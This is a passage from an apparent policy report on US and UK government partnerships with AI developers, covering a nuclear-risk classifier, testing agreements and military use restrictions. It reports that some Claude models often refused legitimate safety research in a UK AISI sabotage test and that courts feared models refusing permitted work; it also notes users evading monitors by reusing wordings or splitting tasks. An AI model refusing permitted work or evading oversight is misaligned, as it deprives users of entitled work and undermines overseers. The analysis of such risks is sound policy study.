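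4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the test.

The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier wrongly labelled the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign.

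The classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, and all its errors were missed harmful prompts. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, then 0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, 80 trials without a false alarm put the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate at almost 4 per cent. Even a much lower rate could matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

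These calculations also assume that the test prompts resembled real conversations. Anthropic wrote that its artificial prompts were clear examples and that real ones were often more ambiguous. If Anthropic reused prompts after refining the classifier, the final score would be too favourable. EASA and Daedalean kept their test data separate to avoid this problem.

By August 2025, Anthropic was using the classifier experimentally on some of Claude's traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Such prompts are probably easier to detect than those from someone trying to hide their purpose. Anthropic reported good performance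 in real use but gave no error rates.

A classifier that misses about 5 per cent of dangerous requests is much more acceptable as a monitor than as a barrier. If someone makes five separate dangerous requests and the classifier's errors are independent, there is about a 23 per cent chance that it misses at least one, so it would be a poor way to block every dangerous answer. The chance that it misses all five is less than one in a million, so it would almost certainly give the company a reason to investigate the user. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because a person who finds a wording that works can use it again.

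### What the stop-work orders affected

After the president's order in February 2026, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

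It is unclear whether the orders affected the classifier, because the court's summary does not identify the projects they stopped. The partners had probably finished building it, since Anthropic listed its development among past projects when describing its role in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science. Anthropic runs the classifier on its own traffic, so it would not need the NNSA's staff to keep using it.

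Anthropic would need people with access to nuclear secrets to keep the classifier up to date, because future Claude models may know more about nuclear weapons and users may find new ways to ask about them. Anthropic can measure how often the classifier agrees with the old list of warning signs, but only people with that access can judge whether the list is still adequate. A court ruled in Anthropic's favour in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the NNSA has resumed work on the classifier.

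### How much of the work concerns reliability

Tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of reliability measure different things, even when they use the same questions. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question correctly on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9²⁰). A tester looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore be worried, even though the model would be useless to a chemist who needs the right answer every time.

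The two kinds of work can overlap, as they did in a recent chemistry test. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, developed 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tried them on roughly 30 models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent of the time. They also answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The test was meant to assess risk, but its accuracy scores would also give a laboratory reason to check these models' answers before relying on them.

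The published work with Anthropic and OpenAI gives a rough idea of what these partnerships have focused on. Of eight well-documented projects, three examined dangerous capabilities: the joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the NNSA's year of testing. Four tested or built safeguards: CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI's work on biological misuse, the tests of Anthropic's classifiers, and the nuclear-risk classifier.

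The remaining project came closest to reliability research. UK AISI tested whether models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the Claude models often refused to do the research, which is a reliability failure if the work is legitimate. One in eight is only a rough estimate, because the institutes have kept most of their evaluations private and UK AISI has published others beyond these eight.

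NIST has begun work that could support reliability claims more directly. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it launched a programme in July 2026 that grades models' performance in selected areas. NIST keeps the test data from developers, so they can't raise their scores by training on the questions. A buyer would still need to check that the questions resemble its own work.

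CAISI has also started working on methods that other agencies could use. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI while keeping data confidential, and another with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. A hospital might use confidential evaluation to test a model on patient records without giving them to the developer, and an air force might do the same with secret radar recordings.

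In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and draw partly on CAISI's experience testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers can use them to limit the harm from a failure, but would still need to measure how often failures occur.

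### Independence and embedded evaluators

CAISI has few resources for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget and a twentieth of the maximum value of a single 2025 Department of War prototype agreement. In April 2026, the government removed CAISI's new director within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. By then, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

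Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening as long as CAISI does not publish its reports.

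OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI and wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems. It also wants a single set of national rules, so it has an interest in a federal tester that could make separate state requirements seem unnecessary. The proposal may still be right, because no state can easily match the federal government's access to classified information.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working within the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Such evaluators could watch a model during training and see failures that government institutes never see. They could also check whether the developer ran its own reliability tests properly, which is difficult to judge from a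 finished report.

It is unclear how far either company has got in putting these evaluators in place. In November 2026, La Nación reported that the companies could limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked what role would remain for government testers if companies chose their own evaluators. Government testers could still test models against secret information that private evaluators are not allowed to see, as the NNSA did with Claude.

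## What do these partnerships oblige each side to do?

Most of these partnerships create few duties that anyone can enforce. A developer can usually withdraw government testers' access to its models, and the testers can't stop it from releasing a model that does badly in their tests. A developer or an agency has to act on test results only when a separate rule makes the sale or use of a model depend on them.

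### Duties in each form of agreement

Two statutes in the U.S. Code govern the more formal arrangements. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets rules for cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners. *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* lets the Department of War pay for prototypes through other transaction agreements. In both statutes, Congress left several basic questions for the parties to negotiate. The table compares both forms with Britain's published memoranda and an ordinary US research grant to a university.

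| | Memorandum of understanding | Cooperative research agreement | Other transaction agreement | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give access? | Nobody; the developer states what it intends to share | Negotiable; the laboratory can share staff and equipment but can't pay the developer | Negotiable; federal auditors can usually examine records if payments exceed $5 million | The researchers report to the funder; a developer that hasn't signed owes nothing |
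| Who owns the results? | No rule in the British texts | The developer owns what its staff invent alone, and the government normally gets a free licence | Negotiable | Usually the university, with a free licence for the government |
| Who may publish? | No rule in the British texts | Negotiable, but the laboratory must protect the developer's trade secrets | Negotiable | Usually the researchers |
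| Who is liable? | Nobody, for breaking the memorandum itself | Negotiable | Negotiable | Depends on the grant's terms |
| Who may leave? | Either side, at any time | Negotiable | Negotiable | Depends on the grant's terms |

### The words of the memoranda

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific of the three British texts. It describes joint research on safety and security, with Google DeepMind giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It does not define "priority" or specify which models the testers will get, how long before release, or whether they may see the parameters.

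The memorandum between Google DeepMind and UK AISI runs for 36 months, but it is "voluntary, not legally binding" and creates no financial commitments. If Google DeepMind refused access to its next model, UK AISI could complain but not sue. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company's announcement, described the memorandum as focused on "foundational security and safety research".

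The other two texts are looser. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists things the partnership "may include", such as a programme for sharing technical information. Both are also voluntary and not legally binding.

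All three memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements. A developer could, for example, make testers sign a confidentiality contract before sending them an unreleased model. If a tester leaked the model, that contract and ordinary law would determine who had to pay.

The US government does not appear to have published the text of any CAISI agreement, so outsiders have to rely on its announcements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 memoranda as a "framework" for the institute to get access to models. In May 2026, NIST wrote that the newer agreements support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements".

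Even that announcement was hard to find for a time. Six days after it appeared, Reuters found that the Commerce Department had removed the page, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain why.

### Inventions, trade secrets and audits

A cooperative research agreement has more detailed rules, but most of them concern patents. Suppose an air force laboratory and a developer try to stop the aircraft-labelling model from failing in heavy rain. If the developer's engineers invent the solution alone, the developer keeps the patent, and the government normally gets a permanent free licence to use it. If a laboratory employee contributed, the developer can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, and the government can still use the invention for free.

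If the developer holds an exclusive licence to such an invention but does not reasonably meet a health or safety need, the government also has an emergency power to make it license the invention to another company. The power covers only the invention, so the government can't use it to obtain the developer's model.

Reliability research mostly produces error rates, test sets and explanations of failures, which are rarely patentable, so the rules on confidentiality matter more than those on patents. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it gets from the developer. It may also withhold its own findings for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the developer. For some subjects, including nuclear technology, an agency can extend this to 30 years.

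An error rate could well qualify, because a competitor might want to use it in advertising, but the laboratory doesn't have to withhold it. An agency that wants to publish error rates should settle the question in the agreement, before anyone knows whether the results are embarrassing.

Other transaction agreements give the government more ways to check how a company spends public money. If the payments exceed $5 million, the agreement must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, examine any party's records. This right ends three years after the final payment. It doesn't apply to a company that has signed no other agreement with audit rights in the previous year. The contracting office can also waive it if it explains its reasons to Congress.

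Large agreements also need approval from a senior official. Each 2025 award to a frontier developer had a ceiling of $200 million. For a prototype expected to cost that much, the official must state in writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success, but does not have to find that the prototype is likely to be reliable.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US university with a federal grant can normally keep the patents on what it invents with the money, and its researchers usually expect to publish. But the developer is often not a party to the grant, in which case a university team studying Claude would have no right to its parameters unless Anthropic agreed separately. Grants therefore suit research on general methods, but a team that has to retrain a particular model needs an agreement with its developer.

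### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It contains four commitments for each company:

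1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
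4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

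The external audit is the most demanding commitment, but its value will depend on details the companies have yet to settle. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. One company could therefore pass a much easier audit than another. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could reduce these differences.

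The Accord also says little about ordinary reliability. The companies accept responsibility for ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended", which could include labelling aircraft correctly, but the areas they list concern dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access. An auditor could approve all of a company's controls in those areas without measuring how often its model makes mistakes in use.

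None of the four commitments requires the government to share data, staff or test ranges, so the Accord is not a reliability research partnership. Its signatories also differ from those of the CAISI agreements. Microsoft signed an agreement with CAISI in May, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five developers whose CAISI agreements NIST had announced by May.

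### Whether poor results stop deployment

No published memorandum bars a developer from releasing a model that fails a government test. NIST describes product improvements as voluntary, which suggests that CAISI's agreements don't either. Under the Accord, the company's own team and board committee must ensure that it fixes any problems, but the company has not promised to delay a release until it does.

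The government can sometimes stop a release by other means. In June 2026, it let companies and agencies use Anthropic's Mythos model after blocking access. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". A politician made that decision, and nothing NIST has announced about CAISI's agreements would give its testers the same power. The case shows that a government may intervene when it is worried about a prominent model, but it does not show that a poor error rate would lead to the same response.

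### Whether anyone publishes the results

None of the three British memoranda requires publication, and under the Accord the auditors report to the company's board. In the United States, a provision published on govinfo, the government's website for legal texts, protects certain information about "other transactions" from freedom-of-information requests for five years.

CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations, which shows how easily publication can end when no rule requires it. Hsiao (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the testing body in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models.

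Hospitals and local governments get almost nothing from an unpublished result. They may know that CAISI has tested a model without knowing whether the tests covered anything relevant to them.

### Whether the tested version is the deployed one

The published memoranda refer to models in general terms and do not require a developer to release the version the government tested. CAISI often tests versions with reduced safeguards, while the public versions may refuse more requests and so fail at different tasks. NIST says the agreements also allow tests after release, so CAISI could check the public version if it had the time and staff.

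When the partners improve a system between tests, the earlier results describe the released version less accurately. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between UK AISI's rounds of tests, so the early results no longer described the product. Measuring the released version's failure rate would have required a final round of tests, with no changes afterwards.

A buyer can solve part of this problem in a contract. The developer could compute a hash of the tested model, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The contract would require the model in service to have the same hash. An agency with its own copy can check the hash itself, but one that uses the model over the internet has to trust whoever runs it. The contract would also need to keep the instructions and software around the model the same, since changing them can affect the error rate too.

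### Whether the evaluator is independent

An evaluator can be independent of the developer, the buyer and politicians, but most of the texts deal only with independence from the developer. Taking part in its British memorandum will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for government contracts. Congress requires each agency to review whether its rules of conduct deal adequately with employees' conflicts of interest in cooperative research agreements. Congress also applies the ethics rules for government purchasing to other transaction agreements.

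These provisions reduce the risk that a tester favours a company in the hope of a job or a contract, but they don't protect a tester whose superiors want a particular answer. The informal reports that CAISI's staff make to a White House office raise this worry because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Its director's removal in April shows how the two kinds of independence can conflict. Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. It was reasonable to ask whether a former employee could judge Anthropic fairly. But the administration was also in a dispute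 with Anthropic, so the decision gave his successors reason to worry about how the White House would view their findings.

### Whether the arrangement survives a quarrel or a new government

CAISI had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026. Members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed. Without such a law, an administration can change CAISI's instructions or replace its leaders with little involvement from Congress. Under a voluntary memorandum, a developer can object to these changes only by leaving the partnership.

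The 2024 memoranda nonetheless outlasted President Biden's order, which had supported the institute's work and placed duties on developers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, he created a voluntary review of models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. The institute kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI throughout, although a spokesperson told Axios that they now "reflect updated MOUs".

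CAISI's agreement with Anthropic remained in place through the company's dispute with the Department of War, even as the nuclear security agency issued the company stop-work orders. But nothing NIST has announced would have obliged either side to continue it.

### The objection that research lends credibility

Some critics fear that joint research makes a system look trustworthy even though the researchers can't stop anyone from using it. Heidy Khlaaf has criticized the 2025 prototype agreements as a conflict of interest, which is close to this view.

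Companies hope to gain credibility from cooperation, and DARPA offers it as one of the benefits of joining AI Forge. The day after the Accord was signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that its controls and audits "should give people more confidence" that the companies' technology would work as intended. At that point, the companies had only promised the audits.

Officials who run these programmes reply that without joint research, a government would know less about the technology it buys. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI". An agency that refused to cooperate with developers would probably still buy their models, but would have to choose between them using advertisements and public benchmarks. The American and British institutes found security faults that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed, which is good evidence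 that cooperation can produce more than publicity.

The reply is convincing when the people choosing a system can see the results and are free to act on them. It is much weaker when the results stay secret, because the public learns only that a respected institute was involved. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing a short notice for each test, stating the version tested, the task, the number of trials and the uses the result does not support. The notice would not need to describe any weakness in detail.

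### The objection that research makes harmful uses easier

Another objection is that a more reliable weapon or surveillance tool is more useful to people who should not have it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its moral objection to letting machines choose human targets would remain even if the weapons rarely made mistakes. From that point of view, joint research removes a practical obstacle to weapons that governments should ban.

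People on the other side expect armed forces to use such systems anyway and think bystanders will be safer if the systems work well. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that research could eventually produce military robots that harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Anthropic's offer to work on the reliability of autonomous weapons is consistent with this view, although Amodei also wanted a restriction until the systems were good enough.

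Better reliability can lead commanders to use a weapon more often, so research reduces the total number of wrong strikes only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. Suppose an air force uses a system in 1,000 engagements a year and it hits the wrong target in one of every 100, or ten times a year. If research reduces the error rate to one in 1,000 and commanders use the system 5,000 times a year, wrong strikes fall to five, but if they use it 20,000 times, wrong strikes rise to 20.

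Nobody can predict with much confidence how much more armed forces would use AI if it became more reliable. The Department of War's rush to field new models supports the claim that armed forces won't wait for good evidence of reliability. But a commander who knows that a weapon often fails may keep it for rare emergencies, and that caution would disappear if the weapon became reliable.

The calculation is different for mass surveillance. Research could help the people a tool harms by mistaking them for a suspect. But if the surveillance is unjust, it also harms the people it identifies correctly. Better accuracy would then let the government watch more people for less money, so the objection is stronger for surveillance than for a weapon whose main danger is hitting the wrong target.

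### When research results are binding

Results become binding when someone who can stop a sale or use has to consider them. In civil aviation, the regulator has that power, so a failed test can shut a company like Daedalean out of its whole market. As the 737 MAX showed, this works only if the regulator learns about the failure. The Department of War has no outside regulator with that power.

A buyer can create a similar barrier with a procurement threshold. Under the U.S. Code, the Department can move from a prototype to a production contract without a new competition only if it chose the original participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the prototype project. The statute doesn't define success in terms of reliability, but the parties could in their agreement.

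For example, the air force could require the aircraft model to get through 3,000 independent encounters with airliners without labelling any airliner as hostile. A developer whose model failed would lose its easiest route to a production contract, which gives developers a strong reason to share their data on failures and accept help early.

The barrier has two weaknesses. The Department itself decides whether a prototype has succeeded, and an official under pressure to field it may interpret the test generously. The Department could also bypass the barrier by buying the system through an ordinary procurement. If a follow-on production contract will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must tell Congress that awarding it this way is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must also confirm that the participants completed the prototype successfully, so Congress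 has a chance to ask for the test results.

Congress can make the strongest rule by passing a statute, which a president can't revoke on his first day in office the way Trump revoked Biden's order. But the law that delays full production of a major weapon until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it doesn't require a good result, so the Department can still go ahead with a weapon that performed badly if it is willing to defend the decision. The law that created the director's post also didn't stop the Secretary from halving the director's staff.

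## What do use restrictions in contracts forbid, and who enforces them?

A developer that can't rely on test results to prevent a dangerous use can try to forbid it in its contract. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms OpenAI published in February 2026 exclude autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control. Both companies' restrictions are hard to enforce, because a developer may never learn how the Department uses its model on a classified network, and a court is unlikely to order the Department to stop.

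### Anthropic's two exclusions

Customers who use Claude agree to Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids certain uses. The Department got Claude through the platforms of other companies, which accepted a special version of the policy. By January 2026, this version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. An analyst could therefore use Claude to study an enemy's air defences, and a cyber unit could use it to plan an attack on them.

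The two exclusions stayed in the policy throughout. In emails to the Department, Amodei explained them largely as a judgment about Anthropic's own models. The company doubted that Claude was reliable enough for weapons and feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also thought that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

Anthropic was apparently willing to consider exceptions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for permission. That would be unworkable for an officer with a minute to decide whether to shoot down a missile. The two sides could instead have listed the exceptions in advance, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles, but they would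 have had to agree on the wording.

The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Department used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it, but the monitor in Claude Gov can't block anything.

### OpenAI's published clause

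OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and published part of the text the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract language is narrower than these red lines.

The contract language starts with a general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The first exclusion bars the Department from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Another bars it from handing other high-stakes decisions to the system if law, regulation or Department policy requires a person to approve them. If no such rule requires human control or approval, neither exclusion applies. The passage on weapons ends by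 citing Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, which requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment.

Suppose the Department used a developer's model to label aircraft for a missile battery, and the battery fired at everything the model labelled hostile. Anthropic's restriction would forbid this even if it were legal. OpenAI's clause would forbid it only if some rule required human control of the battery. If an operator had ten seconds to cancel each shot, it would be unclear whether either contract forbade the use. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI's contract requires "human responsibility" for autonomous weapons. Glover (2026) points out in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that this could mean only that somebody answers for the shot afterwards.

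The original text on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" do not prohibit monitoring completely and leave officials discretion. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* describes a more specific problem that Amodei had raised, which is that the government can legally buy commercial data about Americans and use AI to analyse it.

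On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Department added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They specified that this includes deliberate tracking with purchased personal data, which addresses Amodei's example. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

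Under the new wording, an agency that gathered Americans' messages while tracking a foreigner could still argue that it had not intentionally surveilled the Americans. Unintended collection of this kind was one of the risks Anthropic had described to the Department.

The published amendments did not change the clause on weapons. As of March, neither company had released its full contract, so unpublished terms might widen or narrow these limits.

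### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's exclusion for weapons depends on what other rules require, and Directive 3000.09 is the Department's main policy on autonomous weapons. The Department issued the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

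The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bans neither kind. It regulates them in three main ways:

- **Human judgment.** Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- **Testing.** Developers and the armed services must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
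- **Senior review.** The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third senior official must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The Decoder notes that the first requirement does not make a person approve each use of force, and that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. A commander might satisfy the requirement by deciding where to switch on a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the commander must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Those duties limit how people use a weapon but don't guarantee that a person checks each target.

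The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. Testing could count as "rigorous" after 300 error-free trials or after 30,000, and the senior reviewers decide what is enough. The third official in the review before development is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a post Michael now holds. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

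It is less clear how the directive applies to a language model. The policy does not contain specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the Department should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Until it does, officials could argue that a model that ranks targets for a drone is only a planning tool and needs no weapons review.

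### Whether the policy has changed

In its June 2026 directive on AI, the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Department does not appear to have published a new version since.

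The Department can also change its policies without telling the public. In April 2026, it approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not release it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The passages are about the future and do not authorise any particular weapon. But a supplier whose contract refers to "Department policy" could easily miss such a change.

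Officials may also be able to suspend a rule without rewriting it. In its January strategy, the Department of War told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but the strategy doesn't mention it, so it is uncertain whether the board could waive parts of it. If it could, a waiver might allow a use that OpenAI's contract had excluded, without any change to the contract.

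### Whether naming a dated directive freezes it

OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Department must therefore keep to the current standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said the company meant the law at the time of signing.

The date in the clause supports this view. If the parties had wanted whatever version was in force to apply, they would have had no obvious reason to write "25 January 2023". The clause also states that AI in such weapons "must" undergo testing, which is a natural way to create a duty.

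Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They read the sentence about testing as a description of the Department's policy at the time, because nothing in it makes the directive part of the contract. They also argue, citing a series of Supreme Court cases, that "lawful purposes" means purposes that are lawful when the Department acts.

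The closest case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s, US regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the court held that this included later statutes. Congress remained free to change the law, and the banks' only remedy was to seek damages.

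A contract can include a "freezing clause", under which changes to the law after a certain date do not apply. Investors often ask foreign governments for one. Howard and Versweyveld found none in the language OpenAI published, though they accept that the unpublished part might contain one. They also doubt that a US court would enforce it. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable when a public and general act, such as a new law that applies to everyone, happens to affect its contracts.

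Their argument is convincing for statutes but less so for the directive. Congress can't sign away its power to legislate, but a department can promise a supplier to test more thoroughly than its own policy requires. If it later relaxed that policy, a court might not regard the change as a public and general act. The Department would then have to keep its promise or pay damages, if the contract clearly contained such a promise. The published sentence is ambiguous, and OpenAI has described only its own understanding of it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, sided with those who see no real restriction in the text.

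Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would not ban the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The date appears only in the sentence about testing, and the exclusion itself refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The 2023 directive also already permits fully autonomous weapons that pass the required tests and reviews, so freezing it would only preserve those checks.

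### How a developer can enforce a restriction

A developer can rely on the customer's promise, train the model to refuse, run classifiers that watch for forbidden uses, or limit where the model runs.

A contractual promise can work even without a way to detect violations, because most officials try to follow their contracts, and a military lawyer who sees an explicit exclusion can tell a commander to stop. Mulligan argued that critics can't distrust the government's reading of the law and also believe that Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have held. She is right that both companies' terms depend on an honest customer, but as The Decoder replied, an explicit exclusion leaves less room for interpretation. An official acting in good faith is more likely to recognise a breach of "no autonomous weapons" than of a clause that refers him to several other rules.

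Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work on a classified network even if the developer has no connection to it. They can prevent a use only if the model recognises it. A request to list Americans who attended a protest makes its purpose clear, but a request to label an aircraft looks the same whether a person will check the answer or a missile will launch automatically. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The developer can find out what the model has refused only if someone passes on the records.

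Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work, as they did when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude. This risk helped the government in September 2026, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the Department's measures against Anthropic. The majority noted the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The judges thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. They also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

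The Washington judges were concerned with what Anthropic might build into a later model. That is compatible with the California court's finding that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, but it had no technical way to enforce its two exclusions on the Department's systems. Mulligan, quoted by Glover, describes the Department's position as telling developers to "refuse whatever requests you want" but not to govern military operations through usage policies. The judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile with this account, because a developer that followed the advice could still face the same suspicion as Anthropic.

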